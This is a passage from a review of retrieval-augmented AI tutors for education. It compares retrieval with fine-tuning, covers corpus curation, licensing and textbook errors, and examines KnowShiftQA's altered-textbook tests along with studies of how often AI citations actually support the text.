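Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing RAG and GraphRAG for Page-Level Retrieval Question Answering* that retrieval helps weaker models more. They used 477 questions about a university mathematics textbook, each based on one page. With retrieval, the F1 score for word overlap rose from 0.475 to 0.552 for GPT-4o mini, a relative gain of 16%, and from 0.276 to 0.384 for Qwen3.5 35B, a relative gain of 39%.

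But Qwen3.5 is weaker only when measured by word overlap. It is the newer model, from 2026, and is probably better at mathematics. GPT-4o mini wrote the questions and the reference answers, which gave it an advantage in a test of similar wording. Chen and colleagues call word overlap a weak measure for mathematics, where two equivalent expressions may share few symbols.

Relative gains also tend to look larger for the model that starts lower. Across the five academic subjects that Ovadia and colleagues tested, retrieval added 6.4 percentage points to the accuracy of both Llama 2 7B, which started at 40%, and Mistral 7B, which started at 61%. The relative gain was 16% for Llama and 11% for Mistral, but retrieval cut Llama's errors by 11% and Mistral's by 16%. A course team should look at how many answers change from wrong to right and how many change from right to wrong.

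The textbook study is more informative about search. The best embedding model ranked the right page first for 69% of the questions and included it in the top ten for 99%. Keyword search with BM25, which needs no training, ranked the right page first for 58%, ahead of three of the five embedding models. The questions may have favored BM25 because they shared 72% of their words with the source page. Students are unlikely to phrase their questions so much like the book.

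When the best embedding model failed to rank the correct page first, its top-ranked page was still in the right chapter 63.3% of the time, often next to the correct page. For about 11% of all questions, the top-ranked page was in a different chapter. Re-ranking is useful only if the model doing it can tell similar pages of mathematics apart. Asking GPT-4o mini to re-rank the top five pages reduced first-place accuracy from 69% to 59%, and the model sometimes invented page numbers.

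### Small models against GPT-4o

Universities that want to run a tutor on their own computers need to know whether retrieval can make up for a small model. *Small Language Models for Curriculum-based Guidance* (Katharakis, Rossi and Mukkamala, 2025) compared eight open models with GPT-4o on a graduate course in statistics and linear algebra. All of them answered from the same 726 lecture slides and other readings. The researchers asked 21 theory questions and 29 assignment questions ten times each and graded the answers themselves.

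They conclude that small models can match GPT-4o, but no single model did so on both sets. These are the average numbers of successful answers, with the best four small models by total:

| Model | Theory (of 21) | Assignments (of 29) | Total (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 20.6 | 27.1 | about 47.7 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 14.1 | 26.2 | 40.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 22.9 | 39.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6 | 18.4 | 39.0 |
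| Gemma 3 12B | 10.0 | 27.9 | 37.9 |

On the assignments, a successful answer had to guide the student without giving the solution. DeepSeek-R1 7B matched GPT-4o on theory but succeeded on only 2.9 assignments. It may have solved many of the others correctly but failed them by giving the solution. The assignment scores therefore depend on both correctness and following instructions.

Katharakis and colleagues also report that retrieval reduced the average hallucination rate from 37% to 0%. They don't define "hallucination". Since Gemma failed on more than half of the theory questions, a rate of zero can't mean that every answer was right.

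### Retrieval against a good prompt

Cakar (2026) compared retrieval with a well-prompted general model on 90 questions about a university. Experts who didn't know which system had produced each answer rated the retrieval answers significantly higher. The retrieval system could search programme flyers and a module handbook, which the prompt-only model didn't have. The result therefore confirms that a model needs local documents to answer local questions, but it doesn't show that searching the handbook works better than putting it in the prompt.

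Adenuga (2026), whose study Adak and colleagues cite, also used expert ratings to compare a prompt-only tutor with a retrieval tutor. The retrieval tutor took the learner's current state into account too. Experts could prefer such a tutor for its sources or for how it adapts to the student, and comparing only two systems can't separate these effects.

### The comparisons in one table

Scores below are out of 100. A dash means the researchers did not test that option, and "both" means a fine-tuned model with retrieval.

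| Study | Model (year) | Test | Measure | Neither | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues | Mistral 7B (2023) | 910 questions on new events | Correct choices | 48 | 88 | 59 | 83 |
| Ovadia and colleagues | Mistral 7B (2023) | Five academic subjects | Correct choices | 61 | 67 | 63 | 67 |
| Kahl and colleagues | Llama 2 13B (2023) | 478 robotics questions | Word overlap | 17 | 32 | 39 | 36 |
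| Kahl and colleagues | Llama 2 13B (2023) | The same questions | Model judge | 78 | 76 | 59 | 73 |
| Fernandez and colleagues | Llama 2 13B (2023) | 1,103 syllabus questions | F1 for facts | 19 | 33 | 29 | 59 |
| Wang and Singh | Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 390 Wikipedia questions | F1 for words | 19 | 27 | 60 | 62 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | One recent fact | Exact match | 11 | 80 | 71 | – |
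| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | Facts from before 2024 | Exact match | 46 | 11 | 35 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o mini (2024) | 477 textbook questions | F1 for words | 48 | 55 | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.5 35B (2026) | The same questions | F1 for words | 28 | 38 | – | – |

Fine-tuning scores higher than retrieval on word overlap in the robotics and Wikipedia tests, but it could raise that score by changing the form of the answers. In the tests that mark a choice or a fact as right or wrong, fine-tuning does better only on the older facts, for which the retrieval system had the wrong documents.

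Small samples add uncertainty. For an accuracy p measured on n questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model answers 80% of 50 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. Asking each question ten times, as Katharakis and colleagues did, shows how consistent a model is but doesn't make the set of questions more representative.

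Some scores measure how faithful answers are to their sources rather than how correct they are. *From Surface Learning to Deep Understanding* (2026) reports that a model judge gave a tutor built into Moodle, a widely used learning platform, 0.97 to 0.98 out of 1 for faithfulness.

The studies also rarely put equal effort into both methods. The robotics and syllabus studies trained their models on material that did not contain the tested facts, so the models could not have learned those facts from fine-tuning. Ovadia and colleagues trained on the right articles, and adding paraphrases raised Mistral's gain from 2 points to 11. Better retrieval can make a similar difference. With Chronos, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 92% of the questions that each concerned a single recent fact, more than the much larger GPT-4o did with ordinary retrieval.

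## Choosing the sources, and what happens when they contradict the model

Retrieval supplies a fact only if the corpus contains it, as GPT-4o's failures on older facts showed. Someone has to choose the documents, turn them into clean text, label them, and remove them when they become outdated.

### Choosing the documents

For a school subject, the education authorities may already have chosen the sources. *PustakAI* (2025) describes a collection of 35 English and 48 science chapters from India's official NCERT textbooks for classes 6 to 8. A university lecturer more often starts from slides, which leave out most of what the lecturer says aloud. Dakshit (2024), in *Faculty Perspectives on the Potential of RAG in Computer Science Higher Education*, gave five lecturers at the University of Texas at Tyler tutors built from their own teaching materials. One also asked for several textbooks and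 other lecturers' slides. Another wanted the tutor to use general knowledge, and would not have used it in their courses as it stood. The tutors ran on an early Gemini model, but a newer one would have had the same limited material.

Adding every available source to the search can also make it worse. *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students* (Shen, Ai and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor built on GPT-4, a 2023 model, for a data science course with 400 students. About 35% of the questions on the course forum were about a particular exercise, which students often identified only by a code such as "P2 Q10". The researchers therefore put past exams and quizzes in a separate question bank, where the system looks up the exact question by its number. They kept these papers out of the main search because similar exam questions would have crowded out the lecture notes. By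 their own assessment, the tutor answered 76 of 91 sampled posts correctly and helpfully.

The choice of documents can affect teaching too. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (Lian, 2025) describes MARK, a tutor that Lian developed and tried in a fluid mechanics course in autumn 2023. Its corpus held the syllabus, class notes and homework problems. Students typed requests such as "How to solve Homework 5.6", and MARK gave them complete solutions. Leaving solutions out of the corpus would be a weak safeguard today, since current models can solve most such problems unaided, so a tutor also needs an instruction to give hints.

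### Clean text and clear labels

A PDF file mainly records where each character sits on the page, so extraction software has to work out the reading order. Formulas often suffer. The area of a trapezoid with parallel sides a and b and height h is

A = ½ (a + b) h

If the fraction bar is a drawn line instead of a character, the software can produce "A = 1 2 (a + b) h". With sides of 3 and 5 and a height of 4, the correct area is 16, but a model that reads the fraction as 12 gets 384. A strong model will probably recognise this formula and repair it from its parametric knowledge, but it can't do that for a formula the lecturer invented.

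Tables lose their meaning when the column headings end up in one passage and the numbers in another. Lian found that putting the section heading into every passage improved retrieval, and repeating a table's column headings should help too. Shen and colleagues used a different converter for each type of file and split the text at its headings where they could. They also stored the name of the source with each passage so the tutor could cite it.

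Images are harder to handle than text. Shen and colleagues excluded 238 of their 620 forum posts because the posts contained images, and MARK accepted only text. Current models can read a picture of a page, but a text search still won't find a diagram unless someone has described it in words.

Labels matter most when two versions of a course are in use at once. According to Oak National Academy's *Changes to the national curriculum*, schools in England will teach the revised curriculum from September 2028, and courses for the updated GCSEs, the exams pupils usually take at 16, will start in September 2029. A pupil who begins a two-year GCSE course in 2028 will sit the old exam in 2030, when pupils a year younger are already studying for the new one. A tutor that always uses the newest document will mislead the older pupil, and so will a school that deletes the old material in 2029. Each document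 needs a label giving its date and the pupils it applies to, and the school should remove it once the last of those pupils has taken the exam.

A course team also has to decide who may add material. When an instructor corrects one of MARK's answers and presses "Save", the correction enters the corpus immediately. This helps the next student, but a hasty correction also becomes a source, and it may stay in the corpus after the edition it was meant to correct has been replaced. Each correction should carry its author's name and the edition it refers to. Anyone can tamper with an open collection, and a single misleading passage can do harm, as in Setiawan's test.

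### Public collections and their licences

Most schools can't do all this for every subject, so England is trying to do part of it centrally. The Department for Education sponsors Oak National Academy, a public body, but does not run it day to day. Oak's government page, *Oak National Academy*, describes its curriculum resources as free, optional and adaptable. Oak wrote in Tes that it has more than 13,000 lessons covering every national curriculum subject. They carry an open government licence, so companies as well as schools can build tutors on them.

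The department's own project, the Content Store, began as a £3 million plan to pool curriculum guidance, lesson plans and anonymised pupil assessments, which AI companies could use to train their tools (Cumiskey, in *£3m government AI ‘content store’ to help teachers plan lessons*). Teachers and companies tried a prototype in June 2025, and the UK government's *AI in education* says the trials demonstrated its potential. In February 2026 a minister told Parliament that the next phase, a public beta, would offer publicly available materials optimised for AI (Parallel Parliament, *Pupils*, 2026). The beta is now open to all users. The Department for Education's *Advanced Support Programme* is giving five organisations extra technical help from June to December 2026, partly to gather evidence on how the store can best support them. That evidence will be more useful if it compares the same tutor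 with and without the store's materials.

The best trial of an AI tool from Oak studied teachers. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports a randomised trial of Aila, Oak's lesson planner, with 464 teachers in 108 schools. Teachers with Aila spent about two and a half hours a week on planning and resources, 49 minutes less than the comparison group, though their use of it declined over the ten weeks. Saving teachers time doesn't show that an AI tool gives pupils correct answers, and a teacher can fix a faulty lesson plan before any pupil sees it.

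A public collection can still lead to disputes over ownership. Kenney (2026), in *Row over claim Oak used copyrighted content to build AI tool*, reports allegations that Oak developed its AI tool with material that publishers had provided during the pandemic, without their permission for that use. Oak replied that the Publishers Association had not identified any specific material whose copyright Oak had infringed. A record of where each document came from, and on what terms, would make such a claim easier to check.

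Free textbooks have different licence terms. *KNOWSHIFTQA* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether tutors follow their textbooks, using five open ones. The physics, chemistry, biology and geography books have Creative Commons licences that allow commercial use with credit to the source. The world history book's licence forbids commercial use. A school could put all five in its corpus, but a company selling a tutor would need permission to use the history book or would have to choose a different one.

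### NeuroBot TA and the price of a narrow corpus

Students notice when a corpus is narrow. At Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine, Thomas Thesen and Soo Hwan Park built NeuroBot TA for a second-year course in neuroscience and neurology. It retrieved from textbooks, lecture slides and clinical guidelines that the instructors had chosen, and was designed to give only answers that those materials could support. The study covered 190 students who took the course in autumn 2023 or autumn 2024.

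Students used the AI teaching assistant more as a reference than as a personal tutor. *A Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Teaching Assistant for Personalized Self-Directed Learning* (Thesen, 2026) reports 360 conversations with 2,946 messages, or about two conversations per student and eight messages in each. Students mostly wanted clarification of basic content or details about the course. Use rose sharply before exams, and much of it was outside working hours. Dartmouth's *AI Can Deliver Personalized Learning at Scale, Study Shows* describes the main use as fact-checking, with few long discussions.

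Dartmouth also states that students "overwhelmingly" trusted NeuroBot's curated knowledge more than general chatbots, but the survey figures it gives are more modest. Of the 143 students who completed the final survey, more than a quarter highlighted trust and reliability, and nearly half called the tool a useful study aid. The students wrote comments in their own words, so those who didn't mention trust may still have felt it. But the study had no comparison group using a general chatbot, and students may trust a tutor simply because they know it uses their lecturer's slides, so their trust is weak evidence of how often NeuroBot was right.

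The main complaint was that NeuroBot couldn't answer questions beyond the course materials. Thesen treats this as an unavoidable trade-off, because the limits that build trust also make the tutor less useful. Students can easily turn to other language models instead. *Medical Students’ Perceptions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Models* cites research in which about 75–80% of medical students used language models for their studies.

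That alternative changes the case for a strict limit. Suppose that the corpus covers 70% of students' questions and the tutor answers 97% of those correctly, while a general model would get 90% of the others right:

| | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor limited to the corpus | 67.9% | 2.1% | 30% |
| Tutor that also uses the model's own knowledge | 94.9% | 5.1% | 0% |

These rates are invented, but the limited tutor will look more reliable under most realistic ones. If students then take the unanswered questions to a general chatbot, they end up with the same 5.1% of wrong answers, and the course team never sees the extra mistakes. The broader tutor could instead label the answers that come from the course. Thesen's group is exploring such a hybrid, which would mark answers based on course materials as highly reliable. "From the course materials" would be a safer label,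 because a model can misread the passage it cites.

MARK gives instructors a setting from 0 to 100 for how much outside knowledge the model may use. At 0, the model should use only the corpus. Language models have no built-in setting of this kind, and Lian does not explain how MARK passes the number to the model. MARK's published prompt instructs the model to decline questions "outside your knowledge", but "your knowledge" could include everything the model learned in training. A clear instruction about what to do when the search finds nothing would be easier for an instructor to test than a setting of 40.

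### When the textbook is wrong

A strict limit assumes that the chosen sources are reliable. Lian complains that language models still explain lift on a wing by claiming that air flowing over the top has to reach the back edge at the same time as the air below. That explanation is wrong, but it has also appeared in textbooks, and a tutor that retrieves it from one will repeat the error and cite the page.

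Textbooks also go out of date. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the value of retrieval with a model that still names China as the most populous country and a textbook in which India overtook it in April 2023. When the model is current and the textbook is older, following the textbook makes the answer worse. As models improve and are trained on newer data, more of their disagreements with school textbooks will probably occur because the textbook is out of date.

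A history or geography textbook may present one government's version of a border dispute as settled. Retrieval then gives every student that version and leaves out other views that a general model might have mentioned. Adding a second textbook to the corpus would help, as long as the search returns passages from both.

A tutor's response should depend on the kind of disagreement. A lecturer is entitled to decide that a trapezoid has exactly one pair of parallel sides, or that essays are due on Friday, and the tutor should follow that decision. If the book states something false about the world, the tutor should give the book's version, since the exam may expect it, and point out the error. On a contested question, it should attribute the view to the book instead of adopting it. The model has to judge which case applies, and it will sometimes mistake an unusual convention for an error. Showing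 apparent errors to the lecturer would help correct both the book's mistakes and the model's. One of Dakshit's lecturers asked for a similar feature that would let students report answers they thought were wrong.

### KnowShiftQA: rewriting the textbook

None of these policies will work if the model doesn't use the passage it is given. Zheng and colleagues tested for this by changing facts in the five textbooks and asking questions about the changed facts. Their dataset, KnowShiftQA, has 3,005 multiple-choice questions at middle-school level: 873 on biology, 871 on history, 690 on geography, 347 on chemistry and 224 on physics.

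To make each question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted facts from a textbook passage as short statements of the form "subject, relation, object". The researchers used these facts to write the question, chose a plausible but false answer, and rewrote the passage to support it. Postgraduate students checked the results. One original passage says that microbes called halophiles live in very salty places such as the Great Salt Lake. In the altered version, they live under high pressure in the Mariana Trench, so "high pressure" becomes the right answer and "high salt" remains among the options as a trap.

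The questions come in five types, which differ in how much the model has to combine:

| Type | Questions | Example | Altered answer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple direct | 610 | What light do night-vision goggles detect? | Ultraviolet | Finding one fact |
| Multi-hop direct | 655 | Who developed an equation for a particle's wavelength? | Maurice de Broglie | Linking two facts in the passage |
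| Multi-hop distant | 708 | Which pump creates the gradient behind secondary active transport? | Calcium pump | Linking facts that are far apart |
| Multi-hop implicit | 417 | Who discovered the radioactive element common in uranium ores? | Jöns Jacob Berzelius | Linking the passage to the model's own knowledge |
| Distant implicit | 615 | Who discovered the organelle behind the process that makes ATP? | Camillo Golgi | Both of the above |

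The uranium question shows how the implicit types work. The original passage names polonium, which Marie Curie discovered. The altered passage names thorium instead, without its discoverer. The model has to use "thorium" from the passage and correctly recall that Berzelius discovered it.

The researchers first gave each model the right passage, so that search errors could not interfere. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the 16 models:

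| Model (year) | Simple direct | Multi-hop direct | Multi-hop distant | Multi-hop implicit | Distant implicit | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 78 | 69 | 73 | 45 | 34 | 61 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 90 | 89 | 90 | 64 | 49 | 78 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 92 | 95 | 94 | 81 | 70 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 98 | 96 | 96 | 84 | 74 | 90 |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95 | 98 | 97 | 86 | 79 | 92 |

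Apart from Mistral 7B, these models could find an altered fact and link it to another one in the passage about nine times in ten. All five did much worse when they had to combine the passage with their own knowledge. Students' questions, such as "Is a rhombus a trapezoid?", often require them to combine the two.

Models with more built-in knowledge didn't always follow the sources more closely. On the simple direct questions, GPT-4 scored 89.5% and GPT-4o 92.0%, while the older GPT-3.5 scored 92.6%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the newer models were overconfident in their built-in knowledge. GPT-4o trailed GPT-3.5 by only four questions out of 610, which is no real difference, and GPT-4 trailed it by 19. The comparison with Llama 3 70B is more convincing, since that model got 29 more of these questions right than GPT-4o did.

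All these scores also depended on the prompt, which told the model to locate the relevant sentence before answering. When the researchers asked for the answer directly, GPT-4o's overall score fell from 87% to 80%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 82% to 74%. A course team can easily add the instruction to locate the relevant sentence first.

Night-vision goggles don't detect ultraviolet light, so a model that refuses to say they do could be defended as honest. Zheng and colleagues reply that the models had clear instructions to answer from the documents, so ignoring them was a failure to follow instructions. That is fair for this test, which measures whether a tutor can follow a source, but it doesn't show that a tutor should always do so. A high score means that the answers are grounded in the documents, even though those answers are false, and the researchers themselves warn that the dataset is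 unsuitable for judging factual accuracy.

### How the model's memory hides a failed search

The researchers then made the systems find the passages themselves. Keyword search with BM25 ranked the right passage first for 82.7% of the questions, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's embedding model, probably because school subjects are full of distinctive terms. Re-ranking the embedding model's top six passages with BM25 raised the figure to 84.4%. An embedding model fine-tuned on the dataset reached 88.0%.

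The next table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the researchers altered the facts:

| System | Original facts | Altered facts | Fall in points | Search × reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, embedding search | 87.5 | 62.6 | 24.9 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, re-ranking | 88.5 | 66.0 | 22.5 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o, embedding search | 96.6 | 69.7 | 26.9 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o, re-ranking | 97.1 | 73.7 | 23.4 | 73.5 |

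The last column is the author's own calculation, not a result from the paper. It applies the two-stage accuracy formula and assumes that the model receives one passage and can't answer an altered question without the right one. For GPT-4o with re-ranking,

0.844 × 0.871 = 0.735

The search finds the right passage for 84.4% of the questions, and GPT-4o answers 87.1% correctly when it has that passage. Multiplying these rates gives an estimated score of 73.5%, close to the measured 73.7%. The other three estimates are also within about one point of the measured scores. The calculation assumes that the model received only one passage. This looks reasonable, because with the top five passages, which included the right one 96% of the time, the estimate would be 83.6%.

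The calculation also suggests why the original scores were so high. Suppose the search worked equally well on the unaltered books, and GPT-4o answered correctly whenever it had the right passage. It would then get 84.4% of all questions right that way. To reach 97.1%, it would need another 12.7 percentage points from the 15.6% of questions for which the search had failed, so it must have answered at least 81% of those correctly. Related passages may have helped somewhat, but most of that knowledge probably came from its training.

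After the alterations, the same knowledge led GPT-4o to wrong answers. The small gap between 73.5% and 73.7% implies that it got almost none of the questions right when the search missed, whereas blind guessing among four options would have got a quarter of them right. GPT-4o presumably recognised the true answer among the options and chose it, although that answer was now marked wrong.

GPT-4o with re-ranking lost 26 points to errors on the altered books, roughly 15 from failed searches and the other 11 from misreading. A course team that tests its tutor on standard facts could see a score of 97% and conclude that the search works, even though it misses about one passage in six. The misses would show up only in questions about the lecturer's own definitions and rules, which are the main reason for having a corpus. To find them, the team could change a few dozen facts in a private copy of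 the textbook, ask the tutor about each one, and count how often it gives the altered answer.

Real disagreements between a source and a model may reduce accuracy less than the invented ones in KnowShiftQA. A model has good reason to reject a passage that claims "halophile" means "pressure-loving", whereas a new population ranking or an unusual definition is plausible. Zheng and colleagues invented the changes because real conflicts are rare and scattered, and so hard to collect in large numbers.

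### A newer model with stricter instructions

Jain and colleagues gave the same questions to GPT-4.1 mini, a 2025 model, and told it that the source was "AUTHORITATIVE and CORRECT" and took priority over its training. They also had to edit some of GraphRAG's automatically generated prompts, which allowed the model to add relevant real-world knowledge. A course team that installs a standard retrieval tool should check its prompts for similar sentences, because they can lead the model to go beyond the chosen sources without anyone noticing.

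The researchers varied how much text the system had to search. With only the relevant passage, or with 30 passages totalling about 9,500 words, all three methods scored highly and OpenAI's file search was generally best. With a whole textbook, the result depended on its length:

| Textbook | Words | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 258,000 | GraphRAG Local |
| Geography | 165,000 | GraphRAG Local |
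| History | 146,000 | GraphRAG Local |
| Chemistry | 77,000 | File search, equal or slightly ahead |
| Physics | 68,000 | File search, equal or slightly ahead |

Five books are too few to separate the effect of length from the effect of subject. GraphRAG also needed far more time and computing than file search, as it had in the researchers' other test. For long books, a team could first try giving the model more passages, since KnowShiftQA's search put the right passage in its top five 96% of the time.

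The high scores on short texts suggest that a newer model will usually use an altered fact when it has the right passage and a firm instruction. Since the model and the instruction changed together, the experiment can't show which made the difference. Stronger models don't always keep to their sources. Claude Opus 5 added unsupported details in Wright's test, although adding to a source is less serious than contradicting it.

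A drawback of the firm instruction is that it also applies when the source contains a broken formula or an out-of-date page. Both experiments used multiple-choice questions, so the model had to choose between the book and its own knowledge. A real tutor can give both: "Your textbook says ultraviolet, but night-vision goggles detect infrared, so check this with your teacher." Neither experiment tested whether models can do this reliably without also flagging a lecturer's legitimate conventions as errors.

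## What a citation proves

A student who sees "[p. 41]" after a tutor's sentence may assume that the page exists, that the tutor retrieved it, that it supports the sentence, that the model used it to form the answer, and that the answer is right. Any one of these can be false while the other four are true. Suppose a student asks the earlier geometry question, "Is a parallelogram a trapezoid?", and page 41 of the current textbook defines a trapezoid as having exactly one pair of parallel sides, so the right answer is no.

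| What the citation seems to claim | How only this claim can fail | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | The model answers from page 41 but writes "page 441", and the book has 380 pages | Look for the page |
| The tutor retrieved it | The model learned the definition and its page number in fine-tuning, and recalls both without a search | Read the search log |
| It supports the sentence | The model cites page 58, which says that two trapezoids form a parallelogram, and guesses from this that they are different shapes | Read the page |
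| The model used it | The search returns page 41, but the model answers no from memory and then cites the page because it agrees | Change the page and ask again |
| The answer is right | The corpus holds the previous edition, whose page 41 says "at least one pair", so the tutor answers yes | Ask the lecturer |

In the first row, only the page number is wrong. If the model had invented the whole book, retrieval and support would have failed too.

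A student with the textbook can check whether the cited page exists and supports the tutor's sentence, but not whether the model used that page. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the source was among the retrieved documents, supports the statement and helped cause it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health information, adds that a source has to suit the reader's situation. For a student, that mostly means that the source is the right edition and fits the course.

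### How tutors produce citations

A retrieval system can number the passages in the prompt and ask the model to write "[2]" after any sentence that relies on the second one. Software then turns the number into a link. If the software also rejects numbers that match no passage, every citation leads to a real source that the search returned. The answer can still contradict that source, as CourseChat's audit showed.

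A system can also write the answer first and search for a matching passage afterwards. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, because the later search is unconnected to how the model formed the answer. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* tested both approaches on hospital notes, along with a third in which the model answers only from a set of citations chosen in advance. Some companies now tie citations to exact positions in a document. Anthropic's Citations API, for example, returns the source characters that each reference points to (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, *Cited but Not Verified*, 2026).

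A fine-tuned model without retrieval can only recall a reference or invent one, and even strong general models make many mistakes when writing full references. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the model's references on orthopaedic guidelines with records in the medical database PubMed, and 49% matched in every detail. The study counted small typing errors as mismatches, but it didn't check whether the articles supported the advice, so the share of usable references could be lower.

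Web search makes it more likely that a cited page exists, but the model may not have read it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that about 5% of the 168,510 web addresses ChatGPT cited were not among its search results. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) measured how often newer models opened the pages they cited. Two OpenAI models, Luna and Sol, opened 9–30%, depending on the model and the set of questions, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 opened at most 3.5%. The models also get some text from the search results, and the researchers could not see how much Claude got. A course tutor has an advantage because the cited passage is normally in its prompt.

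### Searching for literature

Students also use AI tools to find articles for essays, so the references are the answer. Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, ran four widely available tools a total of sixteen times. Some runs used an ordinary request, and others used a Boolean query, which combines search terms with words such as AND and OR. Each run could return up to 20 records. Kudelka checked whether each record had a working DOI (the permanent identifier publishers give an article) and compared the results with a list from a librarian's search.

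Ordinary requests often returned too few records, included faulty references and overlapped little with the librarian's list. Boolean queries produced more records that Kudelka could verify, but the results still varied between runs. This is a problem even when every article is real. If two runs each return 20 real articles and share eight, they return 32 different articles in total, only a quarter of which appear in both. A student who searched once would not know that a second run might have led to a different essay.

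The audit included only sixteen runs across four tools and two kinds of search, so it is better evidence that instability occurs than of how much to expect. Kudelka recommends that students verify DOIs and record how they searched. A working DOI shows that an article exists, but the student still has to read the article to find out whether it supports the essay's argument.

### Citation recall and precision

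To measure support, researchers usually ask two things: how many sentences have adequate sources, and how many of the citations are needed. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned these into two scores:

citation recall = sentences that their cited passages fully support / all sentences

citation precision = relevant citations on fully supported sentences / all citations

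A second model judges whether a text supports a sentence. Write φ(C, s) = 1 if the cited passages C, taken together, support the sentence s, and 0 if they don't. A citation c is irrelevant if

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

In other words, c can't support the sentence alone, and the other citations support it just as well without c. A second source that supports the sentence by itself therefore doesn't lower the score.

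Suppose the geometry tutor has the three passages from the earlier search example: [1] the definition of a trapezoid, [2] the definition of a parallelogram and [3] the passage on area. The tutor gives this five-sentence answer:

| Sentence | Supported? | Relevant citations |
|---|---|---|
| A trapezoid has exactly one pair of parallel sides [1]. | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| A parallelogram has two pairs [2]. | Yes | 1 of 1 |
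| So a parallelogram is not a trapezoid [1][2][3]. | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| The area of a trapezoid is ½(a + b)h [3]. | No | 0 of 1 |
| Some other textbooks define trapezoids more broadly. | No | No citations |

Citation recall is 3/5 = 60%, and citation precision is 4/6 = 67%. In the third sentence, the first two passages are both necessary, but the one on area adds nothing. The fourth sentence is unsupported because passage [3] compares the areas of the two shapes but does not include the formula.

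All five sentences are true, so an answer can be correct despite low citation scores. A wrong answer taken from the previous edition could also score 100% on both measures. Neither score shows whether the model used the passages. Both treat each sentence as a unit, so a sentence with one supported and one unsupported fact counts as a failure. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes a later method, ALiiCE, that splits sentences into separate claims before scoring them.

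### How often cited sources support the text

Gao and colleagues introduced the two scores with ALCE, the first public benchmark to measure citations automatically. It has 3,000 questions, 1,000 from each of three existing datasets. On ambiguous factual questions, such as when the US broke away from England, the 2023 version of ChatGPT received five Wikipedia passages and had a citation recall of 74% and a precision of 73%. GPT-4 had a recall of 69% and a precision of 76%. On open-ended "how" and "why" questions, around half of the answers from either model lacked full citation support.

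ALCE also showed a weakness in adding citations after an answer is written. Without passages, ChatGPT gave 38% of the expected short answers on the ambiguous questions, almost as many as the 40% it gave with them. But when software attached the best-matching passage to each sentence ChatGPT had written without passages, citation recall was only 27%. The researchers scored correctness separately from citation quality because a system could get nearly perfect citation scores by copying the top passage and citing it, whether or not it covered the question.

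Recent studies have tested commercial products on the open web. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited research agents, which search repeatedly before writing a report, and search engines that write answers. Some of these systems listed many sources that they never cited, which made the answers look better supported than they were. Onweller and colleagues gave 130 research questions to 14 models and had another model check each cited page.

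Two studies audited AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) checked 98,020 claims from answers to trending searches. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used 3,611 realistic health questions.

| Study | What the researchers tested | What counted as support | Share with support |
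|---|---|---|---|
| Venkit and colleagues | Search engines and research agents | The page cited for a statement | 40–80% |
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 leading commercial models | The page cited for a claim | 39–77% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, trending searches | Any page the overview cited | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews, health questions | A page cited for that statement | 57% |

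The last two rows differ by more than 30 percentage points, although both concern the same Google product. The focus on health is unlikely to explain the gap, because health scored highest in Xu and colleagues' audit, at 95%. Part of the difference probably comes from how each group measured support. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the pages attached to the statement. The health questions were also much longer than typical searches. The stricter measure is closer to what a student will experience when clicking the link next to a sentence.

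Both figures may be too low. Xu and colleagues couldn't read social media and video pages, and they estimate that the unsupported share could fall from 11% to 5.3% if those pages backed every claim in question. Most unsupported claims were missing from the sources, and cited pages contradicted only 2.7% of all claims. Agnoli and colleagues corrected their figure for their checking model's tendency to miss support, but that model agreed with people on only 81% of a sample. They also found that another 21% of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

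In Onweller and colleagues' study, over 94% of the leading models' links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic, so a quick glance at a source would seldom reveal a problem. More searching made the citations worse. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, both 2026 models. The researchers suspect that the models mixed up facts from too many pages. Their scoring was also strict, because they applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have meant it to cover.

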